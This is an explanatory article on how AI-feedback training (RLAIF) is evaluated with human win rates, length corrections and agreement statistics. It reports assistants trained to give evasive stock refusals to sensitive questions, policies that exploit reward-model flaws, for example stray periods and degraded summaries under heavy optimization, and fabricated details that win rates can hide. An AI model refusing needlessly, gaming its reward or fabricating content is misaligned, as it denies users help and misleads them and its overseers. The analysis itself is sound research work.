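# What human win rates show about models trained on AI feedback

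## How models are trained by one judge and tested by another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers written by people. Many developers then add a stage in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones picked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is another language model.

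Developers often test the finished model in much the same way they trained it. Judges compare its answers with a rival's, and the developer publishes the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer the new model. If a language model supplied the training preferences and people judged the test, whether the human result is an independent check on the AI's labels depends on how both sets of judgments were produced.

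The *policy* is the language model in training. The *labeler* is the judge, human or AI, whose preferences supply the training signal. The *evaluator* is the judge whose verdict on the finished policy the developer reports. The *target standard* is the judgment that careful experts with enough time would reach on what the developer wants judged, such as the correctness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. Labelers and evaluators both stand in for the target standard, and the judgments of either can differ from it.

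### From answer pairs to a finished policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the now-standard form of the pipeline in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts, and they began with a policy that had already learned to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, its earlier version and the human-written originals, and sent them in pairs to hired labelers, who picked the better one. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

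That is a lot of reading for people and very little for reinforcement learning, during which the policy wrote about a million summaries. So the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices and to stand in for them. The reward model takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. If the labeler preferred summary $y_w$ to summary $y_l$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

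$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The logistic function turns the gap between two scores into the predicted probability that the labeler picks $y_w$. If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such data can only determine differences between scores, since adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A high score therefore means that the labeler is likely to prefer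 the summary to the alternatives. The formula has no separate term for whether the summary is true, so if labelers tend to miss a certain kind of error, the loss does not train the reward model to penalize it.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The full reward includes a penalty:

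$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how probable the summary is under the new policy, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, and under the supervised model it started from, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the supervised model. The penalty matters because the reward model has only learned from a certain range of summaries and becomes unreliable outside it. Stiennon and colleagues checked this by training several policies against an early reward model, each with a different amount of optimization, and showing the resulting summaries to labelers. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

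A rising reward score therefore can't serve as the final result, so the pipeline ends with a new comparison by judges. In the 2020 comparison, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

### People in both roles

The labelers and evaluators in that project came from the same workforce, which the researchers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services. The target standard was the researchers' own. They described the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. They hired labelers because they couldn't do tens of thousands of comparisons themselves.

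Even when people did all the judging, there were three standards, and they could differ. An earlier, similar project had produced summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room, dismissed the weakest performers and kept checking how often labelers and researchers made the same choices. When researchers discussed difficult comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, well above what they reached separately. This is some evidence that a target standard exists beyond anyone's quick vote, though discussion can also produce agreement because people defer to each other.

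A policy that has learned one workforce's preferences has an unfair advantage over the supervised baselines when the same workforce grades the outputs.

### Constitutional AI separates them

Two years later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a language model for part of the labeling. They wanted supervision that could keep up as AI systems grew more capable, and they wanted to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time.

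*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* started with an assistant that RLHF had trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it would comply with harmful requests. The assistant answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to written principles (the "constitution"). A model was then fine-tuned on the rewrites and produced two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model assigned to A and B became the label, so a label could record a 70–30 preference as well as a firm choice.

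From that point the pipeline was the same as in RLHF. In Liu and colleagues' notation, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. Researchers at Google later compared the two methods on summarization and dialogue.

The AI labeled 182,831 comparisons, but only for harmlessness. People labeled another 135,296 for helpfulness, and both sets were used to train a single reward model. When human evaluators found the finished assistant helpful, they were therefore mostly judging what other people had taught it, and only their harmlessness judgments are direct evidence about the AI's labels.

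Those verdicts came from crowdworkers, people hired through online platforms for short rating tasks. Each worker wrote the human side of a conversation, received replies from two models at every turn and chose between them. Across 24 snapshots of the models, workers made 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues converted these into scores on the Elo system used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The model trained with AI harmlessness labels scored as more harmless than the models trained with human labels, and it lost little helpfulness.

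### Choosing the evaluator's instructions

On its face that is people confirming the AI's labels. The rules of the test complicate the picture.

In Anthropic's earlier work, workers judging harmlessness picked the more harmless of two replies. Few replies are more harmless than a flat refusal, and the assistant trained on these judgments often answered sensitive questions with stock phrases like "I can't answer that". For the 2022 tests, Bai and colleagues told workers that if two replies were similarly harmless, they should choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the evasive one. Workers from the company Surge AI carried out these tests, whereas the earlier labels and tests had come mainly from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

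Now take the rival policy, the one with human harmlessness labels. Its labels dated from the earlier period, when evasive replies tended to win. Its evaluators worked under a rule that marked evasive replies down. Bai and colleagues are open about this, and suspect that the new rule lowered this policy's scores while raising those of the policy with helpfulness training alone. The rival's harmlessness Elo even fell in the later stages of training. Yet on a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, from 0 to 4, the same policy kept improving. (The scores on that scale came from a language model that had learned to predict how successful people would rate their own attempts to provoke harmful output.)

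The crowdworkers' preference for the AI-labeled policy therefore reflects both the quality of the AI's labels and the disadvantage of a rival trained on labels made under an older instruction. A cleaner test of the labels would have had people relabel the old answer pairs under the new instruction, then trained a rival on those labels. Anthropic wanted an assistant that explains its refusals, and the new instruction was probably closer to that goal than the old one. But the developers wrote the standard that the evaluators applied, and a different wording could have produced a different gap.

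In a follow-up study, the same instruction put AI labels at a disadvantage. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced the long constitution with variations on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They trained one reward model on only 97,706 AI-labeled comparisons and another on the same comparisons plus an equal number of human judgments of helpfulness. They then trained a policy against each reward model, and a third policy using the original Constitutional AI recipe.

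The policy trained with only AI labels became less and less helpful, and late in training its harmlessness Elo dropped as well. Kundu and colleagues attribute the Elo drop to the policy's growing evasiveness, which crowdworkers had been instructed to penalize even when both replies were harmless. By the absolute harmfulness score, the same policy appeared to be the most harmless of the three. Someone who saw only the crowdworkers' scores might conclude that AI labels had failed to teach harmlessness, their sole purpose, but the absolute scores alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The two measures define harmlessness differently, and neither is a neutral measure of the policy.

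### Four combinations of judges

Either role can go to people or to an AI, which gives four combinations. The summarization project used people for both. Constitutional AI used an AI labeler and human evaluators. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Collective Constitutional AI*, with principles gathered from about a thousand US adults. They trained one policy on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else identical. US-based raters from Surge AI then made 500 comparisons for each pair of models and found little difference between the two in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a standard test of social bias, however, the policy trained on the public's principles was less biased on all nine dimensions. Changing the AI labeler's instructions had altered the policy in a way that barely showed in head-to-head human comparisons.

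In *RLTHF*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised model they had both started from.

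| Labeler | Evaluator | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Stiennon and colleagues | 61% win rate against human-written summaries |
| AI, for harmlessness | People | Bai and colleagues | Higher harmlessness Elo than policies with human labels |
| People | AI | Xu and colleagues | Win rate against the supervised model: 55.7% on dialogue, 60.2% on summaries |
| AI | AI | Xu and colleagues | Win rate against the supervised model: 49.2% on dialogue, 59.2% on summaries |

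The bottom two rows use the same test, so their numbers are comparable. The AI evaluator rated the policy trained on human labels well above the one trained on AI labels for dialogue, and about equal to it for summaries. An AI evaluator evidently doesn't always favor the policy trained on AI labels, at least when the evaluator and the labeler come from different companies.

### Who labels and who evaluates now

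Recent technical reports seldom fit into one row of that table. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a large collection of preference data. Human graders disagreed with one another on about 20–30% of the samples examined. For mathematics prompts, Apple's team replaced preferences with rules that check the answer. In the reported human evaluations, the version with RLHF beat the supervised version by a ratio of 16 to 9. But while tuning the model's performance across languages, the team used GPT-4o as a judge and adjusted its prompt until the automatic results agreed well with human ones.

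NVIDIA trained its recent models with an AI judge that was itself trained on human labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company turned Qwen3-235B, a large open model, into a reward model using two sets of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same recipe. The reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. One of the human preference sets, HelpSteer3, includes written reasons from professional annotators, so its labels contain much more information than a crowdworker's choice alone.

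AI can also filter existing labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) combines HelpSteer3 with three other preference collections as training data. Another Qwen model judged the pairs, and the researchers discarded those where its choice contradicted the existing label. This presumably removes some careless labels, but it also removes any pair where a person noticed something the model missed, and it keeps pairs that both got wrong. *SIGMA* (2026) uses the model being trained as the labeler too. The model grades its own answers, one criterion at a time in separate calls, and the average of its pass-or-fail verdicts becomes the reward.

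*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is the closest recent match to a case where human judgments seem to support an automated training signal. The researchers trained a policy with a prompt-based reward pipeline, then had AI and human evaluators compare it blind with the model it started from. Four language models preferred the new policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The human evaluators also favored it. By majority vote, they preferred the new policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The test was small and the human evaluators were non-experts, so the researchers describe it as a "diagnostic preference check" rather than a definitive human evaluation.

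## What a human win rate measures

Constitutional AI used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, so it couldn't show what AI labels achieve alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same answer pairs, then asked people to rank the two policies' outputs. People liked them about equally. This is the standard example of a human result that seems to confirm AI labels, and Liu and colleagues cite it in their survey as a sign that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost.

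### The Google experiment

Lee and colleagues studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took the answer pairs and human labels from existing datasets. The summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project. The dialogues came from Anthropic, with more than 40,000 training examples each for helpful and harmless dialogue.

The AI labels came from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not trained specifically for labeling. The researchers showed it a prompt and two candidate answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Its instructions for summaries define coherence, accuracy and coverage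 in nearly the same words as a scoring guide that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their human labelers.

The policies and reward models all started from versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is much smaller than the labeler. Apart from the labels, the two arms of the experiment were trained in nearly the same way, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels much better than the one in Constitutional AI.

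For the final test, evaluators saw a new prompt with answers from several policies and ranked the answers from best to worst, without ties. Lee and colleagues then converted the rankings into win rates for each pair of policies. For harmless dialogue, many answers were equally safe and so hard to rank, so evaluators marked each answer as harmless or harmful instead. Three independent raters judged each of the roughly 2,000 items.

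To measure how well the raters agreed, the researchers used Kendall's W. For $m$ raters who each rank $n$ answers,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Each answer's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three raters all rank three answers the same way, W is 1. If two of them agree and the third swaps the top two answers, W is 0.78. Lee and colleagues' sessions produced values of 0.6 to 0.7, which they call a reasonable level of agreement. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because three raters ranking at random would average 0.33. A value of 0.6 to 0.7 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.40 to 0.55 between pairs of raters' rankings.

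On summaries, evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to the supervised model 71% of the time and the RLHF policy to the supervised model 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the methods directly, the RLAIF policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue.

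AI labels clearly beat human labels only on harmless dialogue. Evaluators judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the RLHF policy and 64% for the supervised model. A flat refusal counts as harmless as easily as a thoughtful answer does, so we can't tell from the harmless rate how much of the gain came from evasiveness.

### Correcting for length

Both kinds of reinforcement learning made the summaries longer. The average was 164 characters for the RLAIF policy, 161 for the RLHF policy and 132 for the supervised model. People often rate longer answers more highly, so Lee and colleagues estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. For each pair of policies A and B, they fitted a logistic regression:

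$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\text{length of A's answer}}{\text{length of B's answer}}\right)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the evaluators' choices. Setting the length ratio to 1 gives the corrected win rate, $\sigma(a+b)$.

| Comparison by Lee and colleagues | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
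| RLAIF against supervised model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against supervised model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Correcting for length hardly affects the dialogue results, but it removes more than half of the advantage on summaries, where the RLAIF policy's win rate falls from 21 points above an even split to 9. Both methods still beat the supervised model by similar amounts. But on a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method showed a meaningful gain over the supervised model after length correction.

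Correcting for length removes some quality along with the bias. A summary with 30 more characters may be padded, or it may contain a fact that the shorter one left out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. A correction that treats the whole length effect as bias also removes the value of the extra information. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to AI evaluators and describes length as a mediator, meaning that a better model may write longer answers, which evaluators may then prefer for their length. The corrected win rate excludes any gain the model made this way.

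*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how much length can affect human preferences. The researchers used outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better ones were nearly always longer. People preferred the excellent outputs 70.3% of the time. That fell to 43.7% when the researchers regenerated the outputs to reverse the length difference. The average, 57%, is a rough estimate of the win rate with length balanced out. But rewriting an answer to fit a word count can also change its quality, so the experiment doesn't fully separate length from substance.

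The regression also needs every model to have produced some long answers and some short ones, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. Otherwise, the length-controlled estimate is a guess about answers that nobody has seen. Stiennon and colleagues had this in mind when they limited their reference summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the regression has learned the relationship correctly, and their own results give some reason for caution. In a separate experiment, an RLHF policy beat the supervised model 74% of the time, almost the same as the 73% in the main comparison, but the length-corrected win rate was 67%, compared with 61% in the main comparison.

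### What the evaluators saw, and who they were

Reinforcement learning produces a series of snapshots of the policy, and researchers have to choose which one to test. Lee and colleagues took four high-scoring snapshots from each training run and had an off-the-shelf language model judge how often each one beat the supervised model. They also read about a dozen examples, then picked the snapshot that did best on the two checks combined. The people in the final test were therefore comparing policies that had already done well with an AI judge. Lee and colleagues selected the RLHF policy the same way, which may have made the RLHF and RLAIF policies look more alike.

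They also used a program to strip certain symbols from the end of each summary so that evaluators could concentrate on the content. The policies often ended summaries with extra periods or spaces, possibly because the reward model happened to score such endings highly. Removing them is reasonable if the question is which summary has the better content, but it also means that evaluators never saw one of the more obvious side effects of the training.

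The lack of information about the evaluators is a bigger gap. Lee and colleagues call them "human evaluators", "annotators" and "raters", and include a screenshot of the ranking page. They don't say, in the paper or in their slides for the ICML machine learning conference, how they recruited these people, what training they gave them or whether any had relevant expertise.

The human evaluators were different people from those who had labeled the RLHF policy's training data. OpenAI's trained contractors had labeled the summaries, and crowdworkers under much lighter supervision had labeled the dialogue. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the dialogue project, reports that at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers apply their own ideas of what was helpful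 or harmful, and screened them on the quality of their writing rather than their labels.

Both policies therefore learned one judge's preferences and were tested by another. The tie shows that PaLM 2's labels worked about as well as labels that other companies had collected earlier for their own purposes. It is weaker evidence that AI labels are as good as human labels, because the RLHF policy might have done better with labels from the people who evaluated it, or from people with the same instructions.

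### From the win rate to the labels

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from psychological testing for checking what a score supports. State the conclusion you want to draw, list the conditions that would make it follow, look for evidence on each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit what you find. For a human win rate, the argument goes like this:

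1. Evaluators prefer the policy trained on AI labels.
2. Evaluators' preferences track the target standard.
3. The test prompts represent the policy's intended use.
4. Therefore, the AI labels were adequate.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two well-supported inferences can fail to form a chain if the second doesn't start from what the first established. One study might show that certain labelers agree well with researchers, and another that certain evaluators prefer a policy. If the labelers and evaluators are different people with different training, calling both groups "raters" doesn't connect the findings. OpenAI's careful checks on its contractors are therefore weak evidence about Google's evaluators.

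That evaluators preferred both trained policies to the supervised model is well established. Wilson Lee, a different researcher from the lead author of the Google study, gives a rule for how many judgments such a claim needs. If $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then by the estimate of Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a test with the usual 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about

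$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments. A 71% win rate needs about 60, and the length-corrected 59% needs about 325. The claim that people like RLAIF and RLHF equally is harder to establish, because it depends on not finding a difference. Wilson Lee stresses that an inconclusive test isn't evidence that two models are equivalent, since it may simply have been too small.

It is more doubtful whether evaluators' preferences track the target standard. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues' data, a woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and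 offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one.

The researchers picked this case to illustrate a trade-off, so it isn't typical. The majority's choice was consistent with their instructions, which put accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. Evaluators weigh several qualities when they choose, and the win rate doesn't show how much each one counted. Two groups of evaluators could both choose a policy 71% of the time even if one cared much more about accuracy than the other.

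Some qualities may barely affect which answer people prefer. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though checking a link takes a few seconds. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinical answers with higher pairwise preference scores tended to score lower on safety-critical measures, and that the winning answers were systematically longer. Lee and colleagues didn't test medical advice, so this doesn't show that their evaluators were wrong. But it does mean we can't assume that preference tracks quality in one domain because it does in another.

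The prompts in the Google study came from held-out parts of the datasets used in training. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that if test items are a large enough independent sample from some population, the score is a good estimate of performance on the rest of that population. Here the population is Reddit posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships, and conversations that crowdworkers had with early chatbots. The results are good evidence about performance on similar posts and conversations, but much weaker evidence about performance on contracts or patient records.

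A win rate also depends on who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. It grouped the votes by prompt language and found pairs of models whose order reversed from one language to another. For those pairs, the overall win rate depends on how many votes came from each language.

### How much the labels contributed

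Even if all of that holds and evaluators prefer a better policy on realistic prompts, the labels are only one part of what produced that policy. Lee and colleagues ran several further experiments that show how weakly the win rate is related to label quality.

In one experiment, researchers replaced PaLM 2 Large with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler for summaries. The small model was a much worse judge. When the researchers reversed the order of two summaries, it picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the large model. Yet human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the small model's labels to the supervised model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. After correcting for length, both win rates were 59%.

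A plausible explanation is that many of the small model's errors were random. Averaging over both orders cancels some of them, and training a reward model on thousands of labels averages out more. Errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer don't cancel, and the reward model learns them. So a model can have a good win rate despite a lot of random error in the labels, or despite a consistent error that the evaluators didn't notice or mind.

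In another experiment, the researchers kept the small labeler but skipped the reward model. The labeler instead scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the win rate against the supervised model rose from 68% to 74%. Changing the form of the labeler's judgments and how training used them raised the win rate more than switching from a small labeler to a large one did.

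Some evidence suggests that comparing two policies directly can reveal differences in the labels they were trained on. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large, changing only the instructions given to the labeler. One set of labels matched human preferences slightly better, and evaluators chose the policy trained on it 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction. Comparing each policy with the supervised model was less informative. The policy with the better-matching labels won 67% of the time and the other won 63%, but the first policy's instructions had produced a 71% win rate in the main experiment. Repeating the recipe therefore changed the win rate by four points, as much as changing the instructions did.

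The AI labels were adequate if "adequate" means good enough to train a policy that people prefer to a supervised model. By that standard, labels from a much weaker labeler were adequate too. Showing that the labels were correct, or free of a particular error, requires examining the labels themselves.

### The case for asking people anyway

The best defense of the human win rate is that preference is a legitimate goal. People use chatbots and summaries because they find them useful, and they are in a good position to say which answer they like. If the whole aim of RLAIF is to approximate human evaluation cheaply, asking people is the most direct test. The evaluators' preferences are then the standard itself, at least for users who resemble the evaluators, and don't need to track anything further.

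Developers usually want more than responses that people prefer. Lee and colleagues told their labeler to consider accuracy, and for helpful dialogue they asked it to consider honesty. They also write that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, the gold standard should be human experts trained to apply strict policies. For those purposes, a preference is evidence about whether a response meets the goal, and developers have to show that this evidence is reliable.

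Human win rates are also defensible because training did not optimize against the people judging. Reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, and a person who played no part in training has no reason to overrate the same ones. Anyone reading the raw summaries would have spotted the stray periods, for example. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied self-preference, the tendency of language models to favor their own answers, in medical evaluation. Human evaluators avoid this problem because none of the answers they compare are their own. But the same study found that AI judges generally gave longer answers better evaluations, and human evaluators often share that preference, so using people doesn't necessarily remove it.

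### A fabricated detail in one summary out of five

A win rate can hide how often a policy fabricates details. Suppose two policies write equally good summaries, except that one fabricates a detail in 20% of its summaries. Evaluators choose the other summary when they notice a fabrication, and otherwise are equally likely to choose either.

Let $f$ be the share of summaries with a fabrication and $d$ the share of fabrications that evaluators notice. The accurate policy wins every comparison in which they notice one, and half of the rest:

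$$p = fd + \frac{1-fd}{2} = \frac{1+fd}{2}$$

The accurate policy wins 60% of the time if evaluators notice every fabrication ($fd = 0.2$) and 51% of the time if they notice a tenth of them ($fd = 0.02$).

With 2,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.25/2000}$, or about 1.1 percentage points. A result of 60% would clearly differ from 50%, but a result of 51% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 53%, and most readers would call it a tie. By Wilson Lee's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 51% and 50% would require about 26,000 comparisons. Having three people rate each of 2,000 pairs doesn't provide 6,000 independent comparisons, because all three read the same two summaries.

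A larger test would reduce the noise, but the result would still be ambiguous because the win rate depends only on the product of $f$ and $d$. A policy that fabricates in 20% of its summaries and is caught a tenth of the time would get the same 51% as one that fabricates in 2% and is caught every time, though the first would give users ten times as many summaries with fabrications. A tie could also hide an advantage for AI labels. When Lee and colleagues read through summaries from their two policies, they noticed some fabrications by the RLHF policy that the RLAIF policy had avoided.

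The calculation also assumes that a fabrication nobody notices has no effect on the vote. But an invented age or date might well affect it by making a summary look more specific. Suppose evaluators still notice a tenth of the fabrications, but choose summaries with unnoticed ones 60% of the time instead of 50%. The accurate policy's win rate then drops to 49.2%, slightly below that of the policy that fabricates details.

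## What agreement between an AI labeler and people means

A win rate reflects everything that happened in training, so Lee and colleagues checked the labels separately by comparing the AI's choices with choices people had already made on the same answer pairs. PaLM 2 Large picked the same summary as the human labeler 78% of the time. They compared this with an estimate that people agree with each other 73–77% of the time, and concluded that the AI labeler does well.

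Their formula for the agreement rate is

$$z_{acc} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^H_i\Big]$$

$D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ is the probability the AI gave to answer $j$ in pair $i$, and $p^H_i$ is the answer the person preferred. The formula scores each pair 1 if the AI's more probable answer matches the person's choice and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores. A 51–49 preference therefore counts as much as a 99–1 preference. But the reward model trains on the probabilities themselves, so two sets of labels with the same agreement rate can produce different reward models.

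### Correcting for chance

Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would agree with the human labels half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that *Judge's Verdict* and many other studies of AI judges use, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two judges chose independently, each picking each option as often as they actually do. When both judges pick each of two options half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5, and 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.28/0.5, or 0.56, which is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

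Kappa is harder to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two judges screen answers for harm and each flags 5% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so if they agree on 94%, kappa is only 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons where the verdict is A, B or a tie. Raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balanced labels can't explain it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one in three, and 84.9% agreement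 would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 implies chance agreement of about 69%, so either one label dominates or the researchers calculated kappa in some other way. Without the label counts, a reader can't convert one measure into the other.

### Comparing 78% with 73–77%

The human range in the Google paper comes from two comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points. Both figures are for pairs of summaries written by the same small supervised model, and they exclude pairs where either person was indifferent. On other material, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest ones.

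The AI's 78% was measured on easier examples. Labelers in the OpenAI project recorded their confidence on a 9-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only examples with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the labeler strongly preferred one summary. The human figures also include choices the labelers were less sure of. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence cutoff for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Those cutoffs differ from Google's filter, but they suggest that a fair human benchmark would be nearer 80% than 73%.

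Lee and colleagues also tried 11 prompts on these examples, with agreement rates from 69.8% to 78.0%, and reported the highest rate. Picking the top score tends to overstate performance a little, though most of the prompts were within two or three points of it. PaLM 2 Large probably agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, or slightly less.

Even a perfect labeler would agree with the human labels well below 100% of the time, because those labels contain mistakes. If each pair has a better summary and each person independently picks it with probability $q$, two people agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Labelers in the OpenAI training data agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a $q$ of about 0.83, so a labeler that was always right would match one of them on only about 83% of pairs. When the person is wrong, a correct AI label counts as a disagreement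 and the same mistake counts as agreement, so shared errors can make an AI labeler look more accurate than it is.

Stiennon and colleagues' data show this kind of noise. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair, because they wanted more pairs.

### Agreement by task and by labeler

The AI labeler agreed with people most often on summaries. The table gives the agreement rate for the best prompt on each task, and kappa calculated by assuming that both judges chose each position equally often. It also gives each reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the human-preferred answer higher on pairs that weren't in its training data.

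| Results from Lee and colleagues | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labeler's agreement with people | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Kappa, if choices are balanced | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Human evaluation of RLAIF against RLHF | 50% win rate | 52% win rate | 88% harmless against 76% |

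Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, as expected, since the test labels came from the same groups of people as their training labels. But the lower accuracy of the AI-trained reward models didn't lead to worse policies. For helpful dialogue, the accuracy gap was 8 points and the policies tied. For harmless dialogue, the AI labeler disagreed with people on more than a quarter of pairs, yet evaluators judged the policy trained on AI feedback more harmless by 12 points.

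If the original human labels were the standard, those disagreements should have hurt the policy. Some probably came from careless choices by crowdworkers. Others may have arisen because the crowdworkers and the evaluators had different ideas of harm. The agreement rate can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how often two judges make the same choice, not which judge is right when they differ.

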